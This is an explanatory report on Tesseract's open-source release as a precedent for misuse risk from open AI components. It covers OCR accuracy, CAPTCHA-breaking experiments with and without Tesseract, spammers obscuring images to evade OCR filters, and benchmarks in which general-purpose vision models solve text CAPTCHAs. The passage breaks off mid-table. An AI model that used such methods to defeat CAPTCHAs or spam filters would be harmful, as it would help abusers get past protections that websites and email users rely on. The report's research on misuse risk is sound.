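# Tesseract's open-source release as a precedent for the misuse risk of open AI components

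## What was released in 2005, and the question it raises

Tesseract is a program that turns pictures of printed text into text a computer can search and copy. Hewlett-Packard developed it between the mid-1980s and 1994, never sold it, and released it as open source in late 2005. Google repaired the code and announced it on 30 August 2006. Open source means that anyone may run, change and redistribute the code, so from then on people could use Tesseract without permission, and no one could recall the copies. The release is a small, old example of a useful tool becoming free to everyone, including people who mean harm. AI developers now argue about how such releases affect the risk of misuse.

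The technique is optical character recognition, or OCR. A scanner records a page as a grid of dots, and a computer cannot find a name in it until a program has worked out which dots make an "a" and which make a "7". *Tesseract OCR Engine* (Ray Smith, 2007), a set of slides by the program's original developer, traces OCR from a digit-reading machine of 1929, through American mail sorting in 1965, to the first software-only programs for personal computers in 1988.

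Tesseract recognises text by comparing shapes. Smith's *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* describes how the program traces the outline of every connected blob of ink, gathers the blobs into lines and cuts the lines into words. It then compares small fragments of each outline with stored letter shapes, which came from a training set of only 60,160 sample characters. It uses the words it recognises well on a first pass as extra training examples for the fonts on that page, then makes a second pass over the words it failed to recognise. Nearly all its knowledge of language is a dictionary that helps it choose between candidate spellings, and it has no knowledge of what a sentence means.

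### From HP to Google

The project began as doctoral research at HP's laboratory in Bristol. HP's scanner division in Colorado joined because it hoped for a feature that would set its scanners apart. According to Smith, in *History of the Tesseract OCR Engine*, the team worked in "stealth mode" and at first published nothing. The engine read poor-quality pages much better than the first software-only programs did, but it was so slow that the scanner would have needed extra hardware, and nobody had yet adapted it to other languages. The scanner division decided against a product at the end of 1990. The Bristol laboratory continued the work until the end of 1994.

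HP entered the engine in one public contest, the yearly test of OCR programs run by the Information Science Research Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV). *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy* (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995) compared entries from eight organisations on more than three million characters of business letters, government reports, magazines and newspapers. HP's entry, a research prototype that ran only on an HP workstation, finished among the top three, and every later announcement relied on that result. But the result, and so Tesseract's reputation, was based on text that a person had already located. UNLV staff had marked the text regions on each page by hand for the main tests, and HP's prototype took no part in the separate test where programs had to find the text themselves.

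The code then sat unused for ten years, and accounts of how it was released disagree. Luc Vincent, the Google engineer who wrote the public announcement, *Announcing Tesseract OCR* (2006), credits HP staff with the decision to release the engine. He says they asked UNLV for help, and UNLV asked Google to fix bugs that had appeared since 1995. Willis, an early reviewer, adds in *Google’s Tesseract OCR engine is a quantum leap forward* that the UNLV institute had discovered that Smith now worked at Google, which would explain the request.

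BetaNews' *Google Promotes Open Source OCR Library* said that the project started at UNLV in 1985 and that Google later persuaded the university to release it. Smith's papers rule out the first claim, and Vincent's announcement contradicts the second. CRN's *Google Open Sources OCR Code* said that Google approached UNLV, rather than UNLV asking Google for help, though it also quoted Kazem Taghva, the UNLV institute's associate director, as saying that Google had taken the lead in debugging. The accounts of the people closest to the work indicate that HP wrote the code and chose to release it as open source, UNLV acted as go-between, and Google got it running on modern machines and kept maintaining it.

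Sources also disagree about the release date. Smith's 2007 paper dates HP's release of the program to late 2005. Smith's *Motivation and History of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (2016) also gives 2005 for HP's release but begins the "Open Source Era" in 2006. For misuse, the relevant date is when the public could first download a working copy, which was in 2006. SourceForge's *Tesseract OCR* (2006) page gives the project's registration date as 27 January 2006, and Tesseract's change log lists the first open-source version under June 2006. Vincent's August post described a release that Google had made "quietly" a few months before. A search for effects on crime or spam should therefore start in mid-2006.

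### What was in the package

The program, in Willis's words, "does exactly one thing". It had no graphical interface; a user typed a command with the name of an image file, and Tesseract wrote a plain text file. It read only English, could not produce accented letters, and accepted only TIFF images. Users also had to build it from source code themselves, and commenters under Slashdot's *Google Releases Tesseract as Open Source* reported giving up on compiling it on Windows and on the Mac.

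The largest gap was page layout analysis, the software that finds columns, tables and pictures on a page and works out their reading order. When Willis tried a two-column page with an illustration, he had to erase the picture by hand first, and Tesseract ran the two columns together. HP left layout analysis out for commercial reasons, not out of caution about misuse. Smith explains that HP had separate layout software, which it did not release because it used it in its products.

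Vincent acknowledged that Tesseract was "not nearly as accurate" as the best commercial packages, but said that, as far as Google knew, it was much better than any other open-source program. The commercial packages cost between $130 and $500, according to Smith's 2007 figures. The release therefore made a fairly good version of an existing ability available for free, without the need to ask a vendor.

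The licence was Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and resell the code for any purpose. At first it covered only "the majority of the code", according to the accompanying notes quoted in *Ocrad vs Tesseract OCR* (Meyer, 2006), a message to fellow developers of a spam filter. The package also contained a neural-network library called Aspirin/MIGRAINES, which had a more restrictive licence. The maintainers removed the program's dependency on that library on 4 October 2006, and from that date, according to the release notes (Tesseract, 2009), all the code carried the Apache licence.

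Those notes also show that the gaps soon began to close. Tools for retraining the character recogniser arrived in February 2007. A ready-made Windows version that "*might* work out of the box" followed in May, and support for five more European languages in July. So for most of its first year, Tesseract was useful mainly to people who could compile C++ and wanted it to read simple English pages. That group included many programmers and some spammers, but not casual wrongdoers.

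### The reasons given, and who thought about misuse

Google's stated reason was its general mission of making information available to users. Vincent wrote that OCR turns paper documents into text that a search engine can index. Outsiders saw a more specific interest. David Doermann, an OCR researcher at the University of Maryland, told CRN that the purpose became clear when Google announced a search service for old newspaper articles that same week, and BetaNews pointed to Google's plans for a digital library of books. Google also hoped for outside help. Vincent's post ended with a job advertisement for OCR engineers, and he told Willis that the project's direction would depend largely on the interest of outside programmers. Vincent gave HP's reason second-hand, saying that some of its staff thought it better for the world to revive the engine than to leave it unused.

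Vincent's announcement does not mention misuse. Neither do Willis's review, the reports by CRN and BetaNews, or two shorter news items, iTnews' *Google re-releases open source OCR software* and IDM's *Google Releases Open Source OCR Software* (2006).

Ordinary readers were already discussing how spammers might misuse free OCR when Tesseract's release was announced. A week before the announcement, *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) described a spam filter that used an older free OCR program to read advertisements spammers had hidden in pictures. A reader commented that if the filter's OCR became good enough, spammers would gain a new tool for solving CAPTCHAs, the tests (often distorted text) that websites use because they are easy for people and hard for software. Another replied that spammers didn't need software, since they could set up a pornography site and have its visitors solve the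 tests. When the Tesseract news reached Slashdot in early September, one commenter noted that there were "plenty of OCR apps around already" and doubted that spammers had been waiting for a free one.

That last comment is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, services and labour make possible. The argument is good as far as it goes, but the commenter offered no evidence, and "already available" could mean anything from a $500 package to a typist. Defenders took an interest in Tesseract just as quickly. Four days after the announcement, Skip (2006), in *Ocrad vs Tesseract OCR*, agreed to look at it after someone suggested trying it in place of the existing OCR program in their spam filter, SpamBayes.

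Tesseract's maintainers eventually faced this problem in July 2010, when someone filed a bug report asking for help reading a CAPTCHA. In *I'm utterly gobsmacked*, O'Regan (2010) recounts that he rejected the report, told the requester he took him for a spammer, and admitted that he had half expected such a request. Refusing advice was the only control he had left, because the requester already had the program.

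### One step out of four

Misuse here means the deliberate use of a tool to harm others, as distinct from accidents and faults. A thief who wants to defraud a company's customers using its scanned invoices first has to get the documents, by breaking into a server or bribing a clerk. Next he has to read them by turning the scans into text, which is what OCR does. Then he has to interpret the text to work out which string of digits is a bank account, which customers pay large sums, and whose payment is due next week. Finally he has to act, perhaps by writing to those customers in the company's name and giving them a new account to pay into. Almost any task with documents, honest or criminal, involves these four steps.

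Tesseract does only the reading, and in 2006 it read invoices poorly because they are full of tables and columns. It could not get into the server, tell an account number from a telephone number, or write the letter. The thief could also buy a commercial program or pay a typist, which is what Willis had recommended to users of free software in January 2006 for text of any length. He could read forty invoices himself, so free OCR begins to matter to him at forty thousand, when the cost of paying people to read them becomes the obstacle.

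Software of this kind is a component that does one step of a task, and someone must build it into something larger before it is useful. Honest developers had to do that work too. Google's *Announcing the OCRopus Open Source OCR System* (April 2007) presented a preview of a fuller system that combined Tesseract's character recogniser with layout analysis and language-modelling tools from the research group IUPR. Even this larger system only read text.

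A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many kinds of task on instruction, such as reading, summarising, writing and using other software. Given the same folder, such a model could read the invoices, pick out the account numbers and draft the letters, and it could also send them if its user had connected it to an email account. Some developers publish these models with open weights, meaning they release the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) so that anyone can run and retrain the model without the developer. As with Tesseract, the developer cannot recall the copies, but a general-purpose model can do more of the thief's work than Tesseract can.

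The release raises two questions. The first is whether it increased the risk of misuse in document work beyond what commercial programs and paid typists already allowed. The second is whether the answer carries over to general-purpose models with open weights. No known study measures the release's effect on misuse, so the first question has to be answered from indirect evidence: how well Tesseract read text, what attackers used instead, and where it turned up in real malware and surveillance. Even if the release clearly didn't add risk, the second question stays open. Free OCR might have done little harm because the other three steps remained slow and costly, and a general-purpose model can make those steps cheaper too.

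## Accuracy tests: how much reading ability the release added

The release could help a wrongdoer only if Tesseract read text better or more cheaply than the tools already available to them. Accuracy tests and price lists from around 2006 mostly show whether it did. The way the engine works explains why it could help only with reading text.

### How the engine turns ink into letters

According to Smith's 2007 overview, nearly all of Tesseract's steps deal only with the shapes of marks. It starts with an image in which every pixel is either black or white. It traces the patches of ink, sets aside those too small to be letters, such as commas and specks, and sorts the rest into lines, following the slope of the page as it goes. It then fits a slightly curved baseline to each line, so it can read a page that is tilted or bulges near the spine of a book without straightening the image first.

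Next, Tesseract looks for the gaps between words. This is easy in typewriter text, because every character has the same width. In ordinary print, the gap inside "11.9%" can be about as wide as the space between two words, so Tesseract doesn't decide whether a doubtful gap is a space until it has tried to recognise the letters around it.

Letters on a page often touch or break. When a word scores badly, the program takes the patch with the worst score and cuts it where the outline bends inward, for instance where an "r" touches an "m". If the cut doesn't improve the score, the program undoes it. Once it runs out of cuts, it tries different combinations of neighbouring fragments, starting with the most promising, until the word scores well enough.

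The scores come from comparing shapes. Tesseract breaks the outline of an unknown letter into 50 to 100 short pieces of equal length and records the position and direction of each. The stored letters, called prototypes, consist of 10 to 20 longer pieces. Several short pieces can match one long piece, so an "h" with a crack in its stem still looks like an "h" to the program. A quick lookup produces a shortlist of letters, and the program then calculates a distance for each. In Smith's later history of the engine the formula amounts to this, for an unknown letter with M pieces x and a stored letter with J pieces μ:

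D = ( Σ over x of [distance to the nearest μ]² + Σ over μ of [distance to the nearest x]² ) ÷ (M + J)

The best match is the letter with the smallest D. The sum over x penalises ink on the page that the stored letter lacks, and the sum over μ penalises ink in the stored letter that the page lacks. With only the sum over x, a "c" would match a stored "e" almost as well as a stored "c", because nearly every part of a "c" is also part of an "e". Only the sum over μ penalises the missing crossbar.

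Tesseract uses information about language when it chooses between spellings. For each way of dividing a word into characters, it finds the best candidate in each of these categories: a common word, a dictionary word, a number, a string of capitals, a string of lower-case letters, and whatever the shapes alone suggest. It multiplies each candidate's total distance by a fixed weight for its category and keeps the candidate with the lowest result. A dictionary word can therefore beat a jumble of letters that fits the ink slightly better. The program can also favour reading "40021877" as a number over a reading with a stray letter in it, though the calculation doesn't represent what the number refers to.

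Tesseract learns only about typefaces from the words it reads well. If a thief ran forty thousand invoices through it, the program would learn, at most, something about their fonts. The engine starts using its new examples of a letter once it has collected three, and Smith reports that this typically removes 30 to 60% of the errors on a long enough document.

### How well it read

The University of Nevada, Las Vegas ran the most careful test. Rice and colleagues had typists independently enter the correct text of every page four times, and counted one error for each character an editor would have to insert, delete or change. In 1995, HP's prototype was statistically tied with the two best commercial entries, Caere and XIS, on everything except low-resolution faxes. In 2007, Smith ran version 2.0 of the public program on the same black-and-white scans.

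| Pages | Character errors, 1995 | Character errors, 2007 | Word errors, 1995 | Word errors, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business letters | 1.86% | 2.02% | 4.27% | 4.28% |
| Government reports | 2.48% | 2.04% | 5.13% | 4.95% |
| Magazines | 2.26% | 2.22% | 5.01% | 4.64% |
| Newspapers | 1.31% | 1.61% | 3.06% | 2.62% |

The word figures leave out very common words such as "the" and "of", which people rarely search for. Overall, the 2007 version made about 7% fewer character errors and 5% fewer word errors than the 1995 prototype, so the public received roughly the reading ability that HP had shelved. Both sets of figures are better than they would be if the software had to find the text itself, because the text regions were marked by hand.

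An error rate of 2% means about 40 wrong characters on a page of 2,000, which matters less for searching an archive than for copying exact data. If Tesseract misreads 5% of words, a search for a name that appears twice should miss both occurrences only once in 400 times. Rice and colleagues caution that the same smudge or odd font may spoil every occurrence, so the true figure is probably higher, but still small. At a 2% error rate, a ten-digit account number comes through intact only about 82% of the time, and the programs in the Nevada test read digits less accurately than lower-case letters. Errors were also concentrated on bad pages, with half or more of them falling on the worst fifth of each sample. In 2006, Tesseract would have been more useful to a thief for finding the interesting pages than for copying payment details from them.

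Independent trials were much smaller, but they compared Tesseract with the free programs people were using. In January 2006 Willis tested Kooka, a Linux scanning program that used the free engine Ocrad. Kooka got 123 of 270 words right on a page from a camera manual, or 45.56%. When he ran Tesseract on the same file that autumn, he counted six mistakes in 266 words, ignoring punctuation, or 97.74% correct.

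Selinger's *Review of Linux OCR software* (2007) compared Tesseract with two other free engines, Ocrad and GOCR, on two single-column pages of 315 and 740 words. He scanned the pages in colour and made black-and-white versions. The table gives the share of words each program got wrong on the versions made with the simplest conversion.

| Page | Ocrad | GOCR | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1, black and white | 22.9% | 28.3% | 6.7% |
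| Page 2, black and white | 30.0% | 49.5% | 0.7% |
| Page 1, colour | 20.0% | 29.8% | 93.3% |
| Page 2, colour | 38.0% | 55.3% | 89.7% |

Tesseract was far ahead on the black-and-white pages and useless on the colour ones, probably because it lacked a good way to convert grey and colour scans to black and white. To do this, a program has to decide how dark a dot must be to count as ink. HP's prototype had a method that adapted to the image, and in 1995 the prototype made fewer errors on most grey scans than on black-and-white ones. According to Tesseract's own testing page, the open-source release did not include this method. Selinger found that almost any conversion beforehand solved the problem, so the missing method would have stopped casual users but few programmers.

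Selinger pointed out that he had tested only two pages and that the ranking might differ on others. Two pages can't establish Tesseract's error rate, but they leave little doubt that it was more accurate than its rivals, since it got 5 words wrong out of 740 and they got 222 and 366 wrong. Smith calls small test sets in general "meaningless", which seems too harsh here. The size of Tesseract's lead depended on the typeface. *Linux OCR Software Comparison* (2010) used a stanza of Poe in several fonts. In the screen font Verdana, Tesseract, GOCR and Ocrad all scored 98%. In Courier, which imitates a typewriter, Tesseract scored 81%, GOCR 67% and Ocrad 21%.

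### What money could already buy

In the same 2010 comparison, ABBYY's commercial program read every printed font perfectly, while Tesseract scored between 81% and 98%. The test text was only a six-line stanza, but the result agrees with earlier statements about Tesseract. Vincent admitted in 2006 that it was less accurate than commercial programs, and Smith repeated this a year later. While HP's code sat unused, the commercial firms had bought one another and begun combining the results of several engines by vote, which made their programs slower but more accurate.

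In a larger test, two leading commercial programs of the time made errors in about 1% of characters, roughly half of Tesseract's rate on the Nevada pages. Henschen's *OCR For Business* ran them on 53 images, including faxes, dot-matrix printing and magazine pages with shaded backgrounds. In about 121,000 characters, ABBYY's FineReader 7 made 1,097 errors and ScanSoft's OmniPage 14 made 1,237. The two tests used different pages, so the comparison is loose, but the commercial programs had the harder job of finding the text themselves.

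These packages weren't expensive by office standards. In late 2005 Channel Daily News listed the professional version of OmniPage at $500, the comparable FineReader at $600, and a basic OmniPage at $150. It tested the two leading programs on a page of *The Economist* and found the output "essentially perfect", apart from the article's large initial letter. Willis had used commercial programs on old books and magazine articles a few years earlier and remembered a great deal of proofreading, so results like these depended on clean originals.

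Many people already had OCR software because it came with their scanners. Epson included a simpler edition of FineReader with its Perfection 4180 Photo scanner, and ABBYY described a broader deal covering Epson's home and office scanners and all-in-one machines, which let users run OCR by clicking an "Edit Text" button. Processing financial papers was an ordinary household use. In MIT Technology Review's *The Paper Killer*, a journalist described using commercial OCR software to make seven years of his own bank statements searchable. A thief could have used the same software on someone else's statements.

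The other substitute was a typist, and for text that had to be exactly right, typing from scratch was often cheaper than correcting OCR. Greenstone's *From Paper to Collection*, a manual for digital libraries, put a typist's pay in a developing country at about $150 a month, in 2001 dollars, for some 400 pages. That comes to about 38 cents a page before overheads, or 75 cents if two people type each page so that a computer can compare their versions. (Similarly low wages later supported a trade in solving CAPTCHAs by hand.) The Center for History and New Media's *Becoming Digital* put raw OCR from an outside firm at about 10 cents a page, on top of scanning. Near-perfect text cost $1.50 to $2.00 a page in all, because people had to find and correct the errors.

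The thief with forty thousand invoices would need a hundred typists for a month, at a cost of about $15,000, to have each page typed once. A $150 commercial package on his own computer would spare him that expense and would probably read the invoices better than Tesseract. The free program therefore saved him at most $150, and possibly nothing, since a man prepared to defraud strangers might well copy a commercial program without paying for it.

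### Who gained something new

The release therefore greatly improved accuracy for people who depended on free software, but it offered no gain in accuracy to anyone willing to spend a few hundred dollars on a commercial program. How much the free-software users matter for misuse depends on why they hadn't bought one.

Price had kept some people from using decent OCR. Tesseract made it free for students, volunteers and small archives, and also for petty criminals, though they had the least reason to pay for software. For others the obstacle was the licence. Ocrad and GOCR carried versions of the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a program built on them to publish that program's source code on the same terms. Tesseract's Apache licence has no such requirement, so a company could build it into a closed product. This helped honest firms but not criminals, who would not have complied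 with the GPL anyway.

Honest and dishonest users alike had difficulty putting OCR inside other software. Bulk conversion alone was already easy on Windows. Nextgov's *Moving into a digital world* (2004) describes how FineReader could watch a network folder and process new documents as they arrived, and Henschen found that OmniPage could run a day's scans overnight without an operator. But these were finished desktop applications. A programmer who wanted to build OCR into another system needed a developer's kit, which cost more. In June 2005 Prime Recognition, which sold OCR for high-volume work, charged $1,500 for a licence with a page limit and $4,500 for one without, with the kit included. It normally licensed each PC separately. Linux users had fewer choices. Nextgov pointed them to GOCR, Ocrad and Kooka, or to a paid product from a company called Vividata.

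Tesseract gave this group a fairly accurate reader, which they could not easily get before. They could run it with a single typed command on any number of machines, without asking permission or paying per copy. It was not very slow, either. On Selinger's 900 MHz processor it took 18 and 27 seconds to read his two black-and-white pages, so forty thousand similar pages would have taken one such machine about ten and a half days, and ten machines about one day. If the release added to misuse, it most likely did so through software meant to run unattended on servers or on many other people's computers: spam filters and the programs that evade them, CAPTCHA breakers, and malware. It is much less likely to have helped someone steal from a folder of scanned invoices.

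### The engine after 2006

The release also gave the public a base for further work, and the version now available under the same licence can do much more than the 2006 one. *Adapting the Tesseract Open Source OCR Engine for Multilingual OCR* (2009) reported word error rates between 3.72% and 5.78% for English, a mixture of European languages, and Russian. The shape-matching method needed almost no change to read Chinese, with a character error rate of 3.77%. The program also gained the page layout analysis it had lacked, and Shafait and Smith added a way to find tables on pages of varying design, such as company reports. This partly fixed the weakness that had made the first version so bad at invoices. DAS2014 (2014), the outline of a tutorial on the engine, reported that Tesseract supported more than 60 languages.

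Tesseract's accuracy on plain English text did not improve steadily. The project's testing page includes later results from Tom Morris, a volunteer who ran several versions on the Nevada scans. Compared with HP's 1995 prototype, version 3.01 made eight times as many character errors, version 3.02 made almost exactly as many, and version 3.04 made 68% more. Some of this may come from how he built and ran the program, but the results still count against any claim that open development makes a tool better year by year. Smith's own tests found a much lower character error rate of 0.47% on 271 million characters of English in 2013. They used different material and ignored missing or surplus spaces, so they don't contradict Morris's results. Smith's tests also showed large differences between languages. Tesseract got more than a quarter of Hindi words and four-fifths of Thai words wrong, though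 the Thai figure is inflated because Thai doesn't put spaces between words.

The largest change came in 2018, when version 4 replaced shape matching as the main method with a neural network that reads a line of text as a sequence. According to Tesseract's training guide, the models for languages in the Latin alphabet were trained on about 400,000 lines of text in some 4,500 fonts. The original engine was trained on eight fonts. The guide reports that the network is much more accurate on documents but needs more computing. In one user's test, recorded on Tesseract's old wiki, an image that had taken 4 seconds took 17 with the network. In 2020 Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Tesseract (software)*, said that the archive's evaluations now found Tesseract "just as good" as commercial OCR. In November 2025 *Tesseract LSTM competitive word recognition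 (at least for certain use cases)*, written by Tesseract users, reported good results on printed words from their own unpublished data. It also found that most errors were in words to which the engine had given a low confidence score, so a user can check only those words.

The lead that commercial software had over Tesseract in 2006 had therefore disappeared by about 2020, at least for some large users. HP could not have measured that risk when it released the code. But much of the later gain in ability came from Google's decisions to keep publishing its work, and Google could have decided otherwise each time. By 2013, Smith's team at Google could test a change to the program on 1,500 books in half an hour, which few spammers could have done. Tesseract's *Information specific to tessdata_best* records that the team trained the version 4 models in 2017 and then gave them away.

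The changes in version 5 have been more modest. Tesseract's *Releases* page lists better PDF output, a new file format and a way to retrieve the angle of the text. The program still outputs characters and their positions on the page. It can find a table in an invoice, but other software, a person or one of the newer vision-language models has to work out which column holds the account numbers.

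## Laboratory experiments on CAPTCHAs and spam filters

Researchers have tested OCR in CAPTCHA breakers, where it helps attackers, and in spam filters, where it helps defenders. These are two of the uses for which a free OCR engine was most likely to matter.

For years the usual CAPTCHA was a short string of warped letters that a visitor had to type before opening an account or posting a comment. United Nations University's *captchas losing ground to ai* traces the idea to the search engine AltaVista, which in 1997 added such a test to its form for submitting web addresses and cut spam there by 95%. In 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon coined the name, which stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

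If free OCR ever added to misuse, the effect should be easiest to find in text CAPTCHAs. Of the four steps in a document task, only reading is hard here. The site supplies the image, the letters have no meaning to interpret, and the only action is typing them into a box. The test therefore protects a site only while software reads worse than people do. Designers can't keep adding distortion, because real visitors have to get through. According to the same history, people failed text CAPTCHAs on 8.66% of first attempts, and on nearly 30% when the test was case-sensitive.

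An attacker's software doesn't need to read well, because it can fail many times and try again. CAPTCHA designers originally aimed to hold automated programs to one success in 10,000 attempts. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought that goal too ambitious and counted a scheme as broken once software solved 1% of its images. If errors are independent, a program that gets 47% of letters right will pass a six-letter test about 1% of the time, and one that gets 79% right will pass about a quarter of the time, though either would be useless for copying account numbers from invoices.

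### Breaking CAPTCHAs with Tesseract and without it

In 2011 a security researcher released TesserCap, a free tool for testing the strength of a site's CAPTCHAs. It cleaned each image and passed the result to Tesseract, which used its default training data and had not been trained on the CAPTCHAs being tested. The researcher examined more than 200 busy websites and several CAPTCHA providers, and published results for 16 schemes. TesserCap solved 20–30% of the images from Wikipedia, eBay and Reddit, and over 80% from some other sites, including the file-sharing service Megaupload. It solved none from reCAPTCHA, which Google had owned since 2009. The figures are rough ranges for a selection of sites, but the other 15 schemes all failed by the 1% standard.

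Bursztein and his Stanford colleagues tested their own tool, Decaptcha, in the same year. It beat 13 of 15 schemes from popular websites, each tested on 1,000 images that had not been used to build or train it. Decaptcha contained no OCR engine. It used simple, standard machine-learning classifiers trained on 500 labelled images from each scheme. Six schemes appear in both sets of results.

| Scheme | TesserCap, using Tesseract | Decaptcha, using its own classifiers |
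|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20–30% | 25% |
| eBay | 20–30% | 43% |
| Reddit | 20–30% | 42% |
| captchas.net | 40–50% | 73% |
| Megaupload | over 80% | 93% |
| reCAPTCHA | 0% | 0% |

The Stanford figures measure precision, which lets a solver skip images it can't handle, so they may slightly overstate Decaptcha's performance. Even so, the two tools did well on roughly the same schemes and failed completely on the same one, although only one of them used Tesseract. This suggests that the design of the CAPTCHA mattered more than the choice of reading software.

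The Stanford team's account of where Decaptcha failed supports this. In one run on CAPTCHAs from the games company Blizzard, the tool solved 66% of the images. It failed on 11% while cleaning the image, on 18% while separating the letters, and on only 5% at recognition, the step that an OCR engine would do. The team tried two kinds of classifier, found that the choice made little difference, and concluded that "recognition was never the bottleneck". The faster classifier took 20 seconds to learn from 500 images, but the whole tool took at least a year to develop, and the team wrote about 80% of its 15,000 lines of code themselves.

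Yan and El Ahmad had found a starker contrast a few years earlier with schemes from Captchaservice.org, which generated CAPTCHAs for other websites. A good ordinary OCR program failed on these schemes, while attacks that the two researchers had written for them succeeded almost every time. OCR programs are designed to read separate letters in rows on a clean page, and CAPTCHA designers deliberately avoid those conditions.

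The published results don't firmly establish how much Tesseract contributed to TesserCap, because they don't compare different engines using the same cleaning step. Tesseract did save TesserCap's developer from labelling a few hundred images for each scheme and training a classifier on them. He still had to work on cleaning the images, and he spent a few months of his spare time researching, writing and testing the tool. Skipping the labelling and training would have mattered little to a university laboratory, but it mattered more to a competent programmer who knew nothing about machine learning. On Wikipedia's CAPTCHAs, such a programmer could do about as well with Tesseract as the Stanford team did without it.

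Specialists could already break CAPTCHAs before Tesseract became open source. Mori and Malik broke two early designs in 2003, according to Gao, Yan and colleagues in *A Simple Generic Attack on Text Captchas*. The Stanford team cites a paper that Chellapilla and colleagues had published by 2005. According to its title, computers beat humans at recognising single characters in such tests.

Later attacks didn't need Tesseract either. Yan's group published an effective attack on reCAPTCHA in 2011, the same year TesserCap and Decaptcha both scored zero on it. In 2016 Gao and colleagues used a single method, again without an OCR engine, to attack the ten text schemes found on the world's 20 most visited websites. To the researchers' surprise, it broke all ten, with success rates between 5% and 77%, and took less than 15 seconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

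These experiments show that by 2011 at the latest a capable programmer could have used Tesseract to get past the tests on many websites. They don't show how often anyone did, because the researchers collected the images themselves and counted only their own successes. Attackers could also pay people to type the answers, and laboratory success rates don't show which method they would choose. In 2012 someone asked TesserCap's developer for help with a bot for a game that showed a four-digit test every 15 minutes. The developer sent sample settings for removing noise from the image and warned that the results weren't accurate. One request is weak evidence, but this person had the engine for free and still needed help preparing the images for it.

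### Reading the spammers' pictures

Spam filters in the early 2000s judged an email largely by its words, so spammers began to put the words in a picture. According to figures from the email security company IronPort, cited in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), such messages rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% in June 2006. By that autumn, they typically made up 20–40% of the spam seen by one large anti-spam provider, with peaks of 95% on some days.

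OCR was an obvious answer. Users of SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had been discussing it since 2002, and developers announced the first OCR plug-ins for the filter in early 2006, some months before a working Tesseract became available. One of these plug-ins, FuzzyOCR, used GOCR, the free engine that did so badly in Selinger's comparison with Tesseract. FuzzyOCR allowed for misspellings when it looked for suspicious words, which made up for some of GOCR's mistakes. A reader of Edge's article on the plug-in argued that if GOCR regularly produced odd words such as "INVESToR", a filter that learned from examples would come to treat them as signs of spam. FuzzyOCR's developer replied that the errors varied too much with font, size and colour for this to work.

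Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured what such a plug-in added. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of the rules an email matches and by default marks the email as spam if the total exceeds 5. They chose a simple plug-in that read the attached picture and added 3 points if it found any word on a fixed list. They ran the filter on about 2,000 spam emails with images that had arrived in their own mailboxes between July 2006 and February 2007. The table gives the share of these emails the filter caught.

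| Other protections switched on | Without OCR | With OCR |
|---|---|---|
| None of the optional ones | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Internet checks, such as blacklists | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| A text classifier trained on earlier email | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| Both | 80.8% | 86.8% |

In the best configuration, OCR therefore added six percentage points to the share of spam caught. The plug-in recognised about 25% of the emails as spam, but the other rules would have caught three quarters of those anyway. The six-point gain does not account for legitimate email that the filter might have blocked by mistake, which the team did not count.

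Those points should not be credited to Tesseract, because the engine was most likely GOCR. The plug-in could run on either, but Biggio and colleagues name GOCR as the engine in their main experiment, which used artificial images, and don't name the engine again for the real spam. They used Tesseract alongside GOCR only to work out how much distortion counted as a little or a lot. Even perfect text recognition could have added no more than 19.2 points, because the other rules already caught 80.8% of the emails. Tesseract might have come closer to that limit than GOCR did, but spam images were mostly low in resolution and often colourful, which suited the early Tesseract badly.

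Tests with artificial images showed how easily a spammer could defeat the plug-in. The team replaced the pictures in 1,779 of the spam emails with versions of a single advertisement, obscuring its text in three ways and to ten degrees but always keeping it legible to a person. The plug-in caught every email when the text was clean. At the highest degree of distortion, it caught none of the emails under two of the methods and about 66% under the third. The complete filter still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails whose pictures the plug-in could no longer read, because its other rules looked at other features of the message.

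Real spammers were already adding random lines and speckles to their pictures in 2006. Graham-Cumming reports that some also tried nearly illegible fonts, and apparently gave them up because their intended audience couldn't read them either. FuzzyOCR's developer argued similarly, in the discussion under Edge's article, that an advertisement has to look appealing, so a spammer can't distort it as freely as a website can distort a CAPTCHA. By that argument, better OCR would hurt spammers more than it would help them, at least where pictures are concerned.

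However, attackers can test their work against any open tool that defenders use. Edge thought spammers were running their messages through SpamAssassin before sending them and changing whatever the filter caught. Anyone who can download a filter and its OCR engine can do this as often as they like. FuzzyOCR's developer said his team tried to keep the internals secret for this reason, but that this wouldn't work forever. A free OCR engine could therefore help spammers by letting them check that their images were unreadable to it. The experiments don't measure how much this helped, but it is a more plausible misuse than stealing documents because it requires no skill beyond running the filter.

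Defenders could also catch image spam without reading its text. Anti-spam companies told Graham-Cumming that they recognised pictures they had seen before and examined features such as the colour palette or the presence of animation. Biggio's team recommended looking for signs of the distortion itself, and thought OCR most useful against phishing emails, which have to look clean because they imitate a reputable sender.

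### General-purpose models and today's CAPTCHAs

Many websites have since moved from warped text to other tests, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus, and researchers now test general-purpose models on these. Some studies still include text CAPTCHAs, which allows a rough comparison with TesserCap. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) found that GPT-4o and a Gemini model solved most text CAPTCHAs without any examples to learn from, except where characters overlapped or the image was very noisy. Neither model needed a cleaning step, whereas building one had been a large part of the work in TesserCap.

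*MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found a sharp difference between two kinds of text. The table shows the share of tests that models and people passed within two attempts.

| Solver | Distorted words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as released | 2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training on these tests | 98.5% | 32.5% |
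| People | 88.5% | 93% |

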